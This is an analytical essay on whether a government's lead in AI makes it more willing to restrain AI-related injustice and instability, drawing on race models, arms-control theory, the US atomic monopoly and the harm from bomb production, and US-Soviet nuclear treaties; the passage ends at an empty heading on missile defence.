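# Whether governments restrain the injustice and instability caused by AI when AI gives them an edge over rivals

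## What a lead over rivals changes in a government's incentives

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) at home to match faces in camera footage and search messages for signs of dissent. Abroad, their armed forces use it to pick out targets and steer drones, and their intelligence services use it to process far more material than analysts could read. Police can jail an innocent person because of a false match, a government can use a surveillance system against its critics, and one state can start a weapons programme it thinks prudent and frighten another into starting its own. A government can limit such uses by law or treaty, but it may fall behind its rivals if they accept no limits. A government whose AI is better than its rivals' might restrain the injustice and instability that AI causes, or the advantage might make it less willing to.

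A competitive edge, or lead, is a capability that a state has and its rivals lack or have less of. Restraint is a limit that a government places, by law, treaty or policy, on its own use of a technology or on use by others under its authority. A ban on selling chips to a rival does not count, since it limits the rival. The disadvantage of restraint is what a government expects to lose against its rivals by accepting the limit. Social injustice here means harm from AI that falls unfairly on some people, such as wrongful surveillance, discrimination or repression. Instability means unrest or economic disruption within a state, as well as a higher risk of war between states. Writers on security tend to use the word only for war. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) mostly do so in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, though they allow that advanced AI could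 upset economies and institutions without leading to conflict between states.

### Room for care, or too much to give up

One argument is that a lead gives a government time to be careful. If its rivals are far behind, it can test a system properly before using it, or forgo a harmful use altogether, and still be ahead. A government that is level with its rivals or behind them risks falling behind, or further behind, if it does the same.

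The opposite prediction is that a lead makes AI too valuable to limit. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that a weapon's military value usually matters more to states than how horrible they think it is. Their main example is that governments have widely renounced chemical weapons, which armies can do without, but not nuclear weapons, which can cause far more suffering. They also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that states kept the laws of war chiefly when their enemies did, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

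The review notes that rulers have sometimes banned a weapon because it threatened their own power, as popes did with the crossbow. This motive for restraint is unrelated to enemies, but it is missing for much of the AI that governments use at home, because software that identifies protesters, for example, strengthens a ruler's power.

States also sign arms limits to gain an advantage over rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A leading state may want a treaty because it would restrict only the weapons in which its rival is stronger. The leader gives up little under such a treaty, so signing it is weak evidence that the leader would give up anything it valued.

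### The security dilemma

Two governments that want nothing from each other can still end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they arm too. A table with invented numbers shows how. States A and B each decide whether to build an AI weapon or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and only the ranking of each state's payoffs matters.

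| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Payoffs in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the game to work out when states escape the dilemma. States are more likely to cooperate when each loses less by holding back alone, gains less by building weapons alone, gains more from mutual restraint, loses more from a mutual race, and expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma also eases if defence has the advantage over attack, and if defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

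A lead changes two of A's payoffs. Suppose A is so far ahead that it can hold back while B builds and still keep most of its advantage. Its payoff in the top right cell then rises from 1 to, say, 2.5. This is more than the 2 it would get from a race, so A now does better to hold back when B builds. But a state that is far ahead can also expect to win the race. If this raises A's payoff from mutual building from 2 to 3.5, A does better to build. Both predictions are therefore compatible with the security dilemma, and the game does not determine which effect is larger.

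Some writers deny that competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It argues that racing brings serious risks to the racer, that the rewards may be smaller than advocates think, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. On that view, the payoff of 4 for building alone is too high, and a government that holds back is acting in its own interest.

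### A race in which the leader can afford precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that a lead lets a competitor take more precautions. It models teams, which could equally be states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

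Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them d. The leader chooses

s = min(1, d/e)

This is because the follower can either overtake the leader or let it win. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is better only if s − d exceeds s(1 − e), which means s must be greater than d/e. So d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the follower to gamble.

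| Lead d | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the first row, the follower could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind would also give it 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to try to win. Doubling the lead removes the danger, and so does halving the enmity, though the second option is easy to overlook in a policy debate about staying ahead.

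In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster can be more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 17% if nobody knows any team's capability, 48% if everyone knows every team's, and 58% if each team knows only its own. A leader cuts its precautions when it can see a rival close behind, and has less reason to when it can't see. Real governments may be closer to the case where nobody knows. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, expect leads in advanced AI to be short and governments to be unsure how large they are and how long they will last. They think this uncertainty will discourage dramatic moves. If they are right, some of a leading state's caution would come from uncertainty about its lead.

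Teams in this model choose once and never see what the other side does next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. They suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms can go. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

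Whether the firms race or keep a safe pace depends on the risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as an effective hazard, λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing by both firms is not. Between these two cut-offs, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

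In their worked example, λ is 0.9, in the middle region, and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows to a safe pace while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is tiny, but a profit-maximising leader races. With the same lead, slowing down becomes the better choice if the rival would settle to the same safe pace once it had caught up. A leader that has already gone far past the safety threshold races forever even in the cooperative equilibrium, because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much.

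Secrecy also makes it harder to keep both firms to a safe pace here, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest because the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Governments watch each other for decades, so it seems more realistic to assume that they can respond.

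Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not pursue a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile rival close behind is willing to take risks and cut corners on safety. In that case the danger to both states falls if the laggard catches up, so a narrow lead over an enemy can be worse than no lead.

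There is little direct evidence on how people behave in AI races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, choosing Safe moved a player one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave them more immediate pay. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to players' choices. Players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often.

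This fits the idea that a lead calms people down, but the evidence is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the estimate for being ahead was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). That estimate applied to pairs who had both just played Safe, and a lead had no such calming effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Two strangers in an experiment are also very different from a cabinet with generals and an electorate to answer to.

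### When the harm falls on other people

In all this work, the party that takes the risk also suffers from it. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* gets nothing if it causes a disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose all their future profits, and the setback in the experiment hit the player who had chosen Unsafe. But injustice usually harms people other than those who cause it. The officials who buy a face-recognition system are rarely the people it misidentifies. Domestic control, a government's use of surveillance, policing and censorship to prevent or suppress opposition, targets people outside the government.

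Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Models of the AI race already include it, since one developer's haste endangers the rest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as one of three parts of the obstacle that racing poses to caution, along with impatience and the contest itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model count only their own losses, and that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's. Nearly all of the harm from surveillance or discrimination falls on people other than the decision-maker.

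A simple condition makes the difference plain. It is an illustration and comes from none of these papers. A government restrains a use of AI if

w × H > B + R

Here H is the harm the use causes, w is the share of that harm that falls on those who govern, B is the benefit they get from the use at home, and R is the loss from restraint. The share w includes both harm they suffer in person and harm that reaches them through a lost election, a court judgment or a riot.

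Suppose that H is 100 and B is 10 in both cases below, and that a lead cuts R from 40 to 10.

| Use of AI | w | w × H | B + R without a lead | B + R with a lead | Does the government hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon whose failure could start a war | 0.4 | 40 | 50 | 20 | Only with a lead |
| Surveillance of a minority | 0.05 | 5 | 50 | 20 | No |

The lead changes the government's decision about the weapon but not about the surveillance, which would continue even if R fell to zero, since 5 is less than 10. More generally, a lead can change the decision only where w × H is greater than B. Where it is smaller, the government would keep the system even if it had no rivals.

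By this reasoning, a leading state should be most willing to limit what could cause a war, because its rulers and their capital are among the likely targets. It should be less willing to limit what causes unrest, which threatens rulers but may seem to them controllable by policing, and least willing to limit injustice to people with little political influence. This order could change where courts or voters are strong enough to raise w. It could also fail if, as the second prediction implies, the lead raises R instead of lowering it, because a state that owes its advantage to AI has more to lose by limiting AI.

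A lead does not by itself change w or B, but the rivalry around it may. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. People cannot punish a government for harm they never hear about, so secrecy lowers w. Some writers go further and argue that AI will make rulers less dependent on their citizens.

R is an expectation, so governments can get it wrong. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate AI's military promise. A government that believes them will overestimate how much it would lose by restraining itself, and a rival that believes them may consider attacking before the leading country's advantage becomes decisive.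 The risk of such an attack gives the leading country a reason to reassure its rivals, because the attack would harm its own rulers.

### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

A government can also lower R without any lead, if its rivals accept the same limit. Such agreements are uncommon, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) find puzzling in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and two rivals that agreed not to arm against each other could settle their disputes on the same terms and save much of that money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, is generally possible if a government gives inspectors enough access. The difficulty is that the inspectors might also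 learn things the government wants to keep secret.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough that the first state would expect to get caught if it cheated (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much about the first state's weaknesses that the second would rather exploit them than keep the deal (the security requirement). Openness can be measured as the chance that cheating is detected. If deterring cheating takes a chance of at least 0.6 and the inspected state is safe up to 0.8, any level from 0.6 to 0.8 works. If the inspected state is safe only up to 0.4, no level works, and the two states arm although both would prefer a deal.

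Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and no inspectors were needed. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limiting air forces would have required inspectors on the ground. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down.

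In Iraq, the secret at stake was Saddam Hussein's security arrangements. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The Special Security Office, whose task was to conceal the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Inspectors who searched the presidential palaces would have learned how to get past the guards, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

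The Iraqi case shows a closer link between injustice and instability than the race models do. A government that rules through domestic control has more to hide from inspectors, so it finds it harder to prove that it is keeping an agreement with a foreign power. If it uses AI for part of that control, the systems inspectors most want to see may also be the riskiest for the government to reveal.

Coe and Vaynman's account also challenges the claim that some weapons are too valuable to limit. In their model, if inspections gave away nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however powerful the weapon, because each side would fare no worse than in an arms race and would save the expense. A more valuable weapon makes cheating more tempting and so requires closer inspection, but it does not rule out agreement. This is a useful correction to Lamberth and Scharre, with two reservations.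 A government that is ahead will accept such a deal only if it preserves the lead. The model also leaves out limits that would sacrifice civilian benefits, as a ban on motor vehicles would have done in the 1920s and as many limits on AI would do.

Limits on AI are also hard to verify without exposing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions are nearly identical and are used throughout the economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor without learning much about a country's tanks, but to check what an AI model is for, they might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies agree on markers, such as separate hardware, that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Lamberth and Scharre are somewhat more hopeful and think that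 states could verify limits on some military uses through inspections, rules on the visible features of weapons, or control of computing hardware.

Coe and Vaynman mention other things that could ease the trade-off: trusted third parties, better sensors for watching from outside, and open societies, which have fewer secrets to lose. *The IAEA Solution* models another option, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the benefit of coming first is large, the pact's success depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

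All of these remedies concern harm that one state can do to another. A state gains little security when its rival stops arresting the wrong people at home, so it has little reason to offer anything in return. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply with limits mainly because they fear that an enemy will respond in kind, but that fear doesn't arise when a government's victims are its own citizens. The pressure to prevent this kind of injustice therefore has to come from inside the country.

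Governments' past behavior under rivalry can test these arguments, but knowing whether a limit was in force is not enough, because a leading government that held back may have had nothing to lose. The test also requires knowing which government led, how much restraint would have weakened it against its rival, who bore the harm, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened.

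## The American atomic monopoly and the people harmed by bomb production

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. No other case comes as close to a decisive technological lead. During this period, the US government offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body. It also began to harm people under its own authority, including uranium miners and Marshall Islanders. From 1951, its tests in Nevada exposed families downwind to radioactive fallout.

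### A monopoly of very few bombs

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the size of the early arsenal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The official numbers below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power, megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
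|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official count is probably more accurate, because the department inherited the records of the agency that built the bombs. By either count, the United States had about ten bombs in the year it proposed international control.

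In a 1949 speech that the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces in part, Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. McMahon was the main author of the law that had put the weapons under civilian control. If even he could not discuss the number openly, voters could not judge what the country would lose by accepting a limit.

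Officials also disagreed about how long the lead would last. In 1945 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought 20 years was more likely. Bush and Conant were right, but anyone who believed Groves would have valued the monopoly much more. The monopoly also became more valuable as the American army shrank. The army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe.

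### International ownership: the Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee and the board released a joint report in March.

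The consultants began from the fact that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb require most of the same steps. If governments merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with a legal plant. The consultants thought this would take a huge number of inspectors, whom Americans would resent as much as anyone. They also expected governments to go on competing and suspecting each other.

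They proposed to transfer the dangerous work from governments to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford, build any new ones, and do any research on explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for.

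The Authority would spread its plants among countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, there would still be plants in other countries, and the consultants estimated that the government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The report did not include punishments. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as relying on transparency and cooperation, which made it dependent on Soviet goodwill.

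The consultants had not planned to set out stages for the handover, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger forces. The resulting section, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, put the steps in roughly this order:

1. During talks at the United Nations, the United States would share some secret theory but almost no practical know-how.
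2. Once governments had ratified a charter, the Authority would take control of raw materials, and the United States would give it the information it needed for that work.
3. On a schedule still to be negotiated, the United States would give up its plants, its stocks of bomb material and its bombs. Knowledge of weapon design could come last.

The consultants accepted that the monopoly would end anyway, probably within 5 to 20 years, and that their plan would end it sooner. They reassured American readers that the plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down. They did not say when the country should stop making bombs.

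### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to lead the negotiations. Baruch presented the American proposal in a speech on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the Authority but replaced international ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion", partly because mining companies had objected. He also put more weight on inspection and demanded free access for the Authority's staff.

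His largest addition was that governments would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. It also reversed American policy. When the United States helped write the UN Charter, it had insisted on a veto so that nobody could send its troops to war without its consent.

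Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. The two proposals differed most in what had to happen first.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the Authority | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic bombs |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls and penalties are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the agreement |
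| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff | A later matter; Moscow eventually accepted periodic visits to declared plants |
| Punishment | The Security Council, without a veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each side's proposed order of steps left the other exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and to trust Washington to give them up later. American negotiators never gave a date for destroying the bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to detect a secret Soviet programme, and the Soviet side never offered a workable scheme for finding hidden plants.

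On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on the American proposal (Kihss, 1946). The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *international control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The General Assembly endorsed it in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6 in 1948, then suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

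The demand for inspection met an obstacle that Coe and Vaynman also found in later arms control. Stalin's government was hiding the war's damage to its economy, and inspectors with free access would have seen it. But a better-designed inspection plan might not have helped. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from his archive. The cables show that he approved a call for inspection bodies in November 1946, after his negotiators were criticised for ignoring the subject. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

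### A sincere offer or a way to keep the monopoly

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including works that support each reading of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe see the period as a rare moment when influential people genuinely considered giving up a monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

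The consultants were probably sincere. They proposed that no country, including their own, should own bombs, bomb material or the plants to make it, and they wanted to release secrets early to get there. Baruch and Truman were more guarded. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Baruch refused to compromise on his demand that no country be able to veto penalties for violations, although a treaty without those penalties would still have given warning of a violation.

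Even on the generous reading, the offer is weak evidence that a lead makes a government willing to make concessions. The United States would have traded an advantage that its own advisers expected to be temporary for a permanent limit on its rivals, and it would have kept its bombs until the limit was working. It accepted no limit on production during the negotiations, and its stockpile grew from 9 bombs to 50. It did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union, even during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949. That restraint mattered, but a government with a few dozen bombs also had practical reasons to avoid a war with the largest army in Europe.

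### Marshall Islanders

On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Navy had moved Bikini's 167 inhabitants to Rongerik, an atoll that could not feed them, and by early 1948 they were close to starving. It moved them twice more that year. It also removed the people of Enewetak to make way for tests there. From 1947 the United States governed the islands under a UN trusteeship that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health and land, but the islanders could not vote in American elections.

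The worst exposure came after the monopoly had ended. On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb called Bravo exploded with about two and a half times its predicted force, and fallout reached Rongelap atoll. American crews first evacuated 28 servicemen from a weather station on Rongerik, then evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days after the explosion. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid disease. The government let the islanders return in 1957, but they left again in 1985 because they did not believe the atoll was safe.

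The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands by 1958, only five of them before the first Soviet bomb. In 1986 it paid $150 million under an agreement meant to settle all claims. A tribunal created by the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion in damages and ran out of money to pay them.

### Uranium miners

Uranium miners faced a slower danger. The ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects in badly ventilated tunnels, and miners breathe in the particles it decays into. The federal government was the only lawful buyer of the ore for more than two decades. Thousands of Navajo men worked in the mines, many on their own reservation, and companies seldom gave them protective equipment or told them of the risk. Their families were exposed as well. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes children in Sawmill, Arizona, hugging their father, Howard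 Billiman, when he came home from work in clothes covered with yellow dust.

Doctors had known since the nineteenth century that miners in the uranium-bearing mountains of central Europe died of lung cancer, and by the 1930s many blamed radon. Federal officials knew by 1950 that American miners were in danger, because the Public Health Service had measured radon far above accepted levels in mines on the Colorado Plateau. The Service began a long-term study of the miners, and to get into the mines, it agreed with the owners not to alarm the workers. By 1960 its researchers could show that the miners were dying of lung cancer at an unusually high rate.

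In 1967 Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz imposed the first enforceable federal limit on miners' exposure, and regulators tightened it in the early 1970s. Compensation began in 1990. Officials had known of the danger for about 17 years when the limit was imposed, and for about 40 when compensation began. In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton concluded that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer, and that the government had failed to require ventilation and to warn the men.

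### Families downwind of Nevada

In January 1951 the United States began testing atomic bombs in the Nevada desert. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* counts nearly 200 American atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962, and about half of them took place in Nevada. Crews usually waited for winds that would carry the fallout away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so it often fell on small towns in Nevada and Utah. In May 1953 fallout reached St George, Utah, where officials did not tell people to stay indoors until the cloud had arrived.

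After fallout spoiled photographic film and Kodak threatened to sue, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance where fallout was likely. The commission gave less information to nearby residents, including families who drank milk from local cows, and its leaflets told them not to worry.

The families and miners eventually sued and lost. An appeals court rejected a suit by Navajo miners in 1985, and another overturned a judgment for ten downwind plaintiffs in 1987. In both cases the judges held that the law protected the government's policy choices from such claims.

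### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. It originally paid $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of tests, $75,000 to those who had taken part in tests on site and $100,000 to uranium miners, if they had a listed disease. Claimants must show the diagnosis and that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough, but they do not have to prove that radiation made them ill. In 2000 Congress added workers who had milled or transported ore.

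The law expired in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000. Under the current Justice Department rules, the downwind area includes all of Idaho, New Mexico and Utah, and parts of Arizona and Nevada. A new category covers people who lived near waste from the wartime bomb project. The downwind programme still does not cover Marshall Islanders.

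Native people had received over $370 million in compensation by July 2024, about 13% of everything paid, according to Native News Online. That implies a total of roughly $2.8 billion. The largest known part went to downwinders, 27,311 of whom were awarded $1.37 billion under the old rules, according to the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 04/20/2026* (2026). By April 2026, the renewed programme had approved 3,432 claims worth $246 million, only 123 of them from uranium workers. By 17 November, the Justice Department (2026) had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims and awarded over $1 billion.

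The new law will also expire, and Stone (2025) argues that this leaves survivors in a cycle of uncertainty. In August 2026, Guam's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, introduced a bill to extend and expand the law (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*).

### Did protection follow the lead?

If a lead over rivals lets a government take more care, Americans and Pacific islanders should have been safest during the atomic monopoly and after the Cold War, and least safe in between.

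| Period | American position | Harm | Protection or redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Only country with the bomb | Six tests, five of them in the Marshall Islands; unventilated mines | No federal exposure limit for miners |
| 1949–91 | Competition with a nuclear rival | Nearly all the open-air tests; most of the mining | Open-air tests end under a 1963 treaty; miners' limit in 1967; compensation law in 1990 |
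| After 1991 | No equal rival at first | Continuing illness; abandoned mines | Wider compensation in 2000; lapse in 2024; renewal in 2025 |

Nuclear testing partly fits the prediction. In early 1949 atomic energy officials held that only a national emergency could justify tests in the continental United States. Then the Soviet Union got the bomb and the Korean War began, and in December 1950 Truman approved the Nevada site, which was closer to the weapons laboratory and quicker to use than the Pacific. Competition increased the number of people exposed to fallout. But officials had earlier protected mainland voters by testing in the Pacific, where the islanders put at risk had no vote in American elections.

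The arms race does not explain the miners' treatment well. Ventilating the mines would have made uranium somewhat more expensive, but the United States could still have built its bombs and would have lost little ground to the Soviet Union. The commission had already set health limits for suppliers of beryllium, another toxic metal used in weapons, yet it said it had no legal authority over safety in uranium mines. From 1958 it had so much uranium on order that it began to restrict purchases, and miners still waited nine years for a limit. Cost, a convenient reading of the law, and the miners' lack of political power explain the delay better than the arms race does. Arizona and New Mexico kept many Native people from voting until 1948, and Utah did so until 1957.

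Ignorance explains some of the harm to downwinders. Scientists were slow to recognise how much radioactive iodine children were getting from milk, and nobody expected Bravo to be so powerful. But ignorance does not excuse the officials who were measuring the danger to miners and did not tell them.

Some secrecy kept bomb designs from the Soviet Union, but some protected the Atomic Energy Commission from the American public. In April 1947, at the height of the monopoly, the commission told staff to classify documents on human radiation experiments if they might turn public opinion against it or lead to lawsuits. Rivalry with the Soviets made such secrecy easier to defend, and the government released many of the records only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

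The court defeats explain the compensation law at least as well as the end of the Cold War, which came at about the same time and may have left Washington freer to be fair. The defeats left Congress as the only route to payment, and Stewart Udall, a former interior secretary who represented the miners, had spent years pressing their case. Redress remained insecure after the Cold War. In 2024 the Senate passed a bill to renew and widen the programme, but House leaders objected to the expense and let the programme expire without a vote on the bill.

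## Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow, 1963 to 2026

The 1963 treaty that ended American open-air testing was the first major limit on nuclear weapons that both Washington and Moscow accepted. They agreed to many more over the next half-century. In February 2026 they let the last treaty limits on the size of their arsenals expire.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | Position in late 2026 |
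|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | From a distance, with air samples, satellites and other sensors | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites, and a joint commission for complaints | Ended by American withdrawal in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites throughout | Ended by American withdrawal in 2019 |
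| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, and the missiles and bombers that carry them | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

### A test ban without inspectors

Negotiators first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Aircraft could collect debris from a distant open-air explosion, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Washington had lowered its demand to seven visits a year, but Moscow would accept only two or three. The two governments and Britain then left underground tests out of the treaty. This avoided the trade-off between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, because neither Washington nor Moscow had to admit inspectors.

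The United States was far ahead in 1963, with about 28,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 4,000 or so. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the ban would prolong the lead, because underground tests were harder and more expensive and Soviet scientists had less experience with them. The physicist Edward Teller opposed the ban because he feared that Soviet scientists had learned things about missile defence from their large tests of 1961 and 1962 that Americans could no longer find out. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

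The leading state therefore gave up little. It also had a domestic reason to act, because fallout was reaching its own voters. Researchers in St Louis were finding radioactive strontium in baby teeth, and the children's parents had far more influence in Washington than the Marshall Islanders did.

Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, and Washington and Moscow each complained about the other's leaks, but neither went back to open-air testing. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty and continued testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

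### Missile defence and the Krasnoyarsk radar

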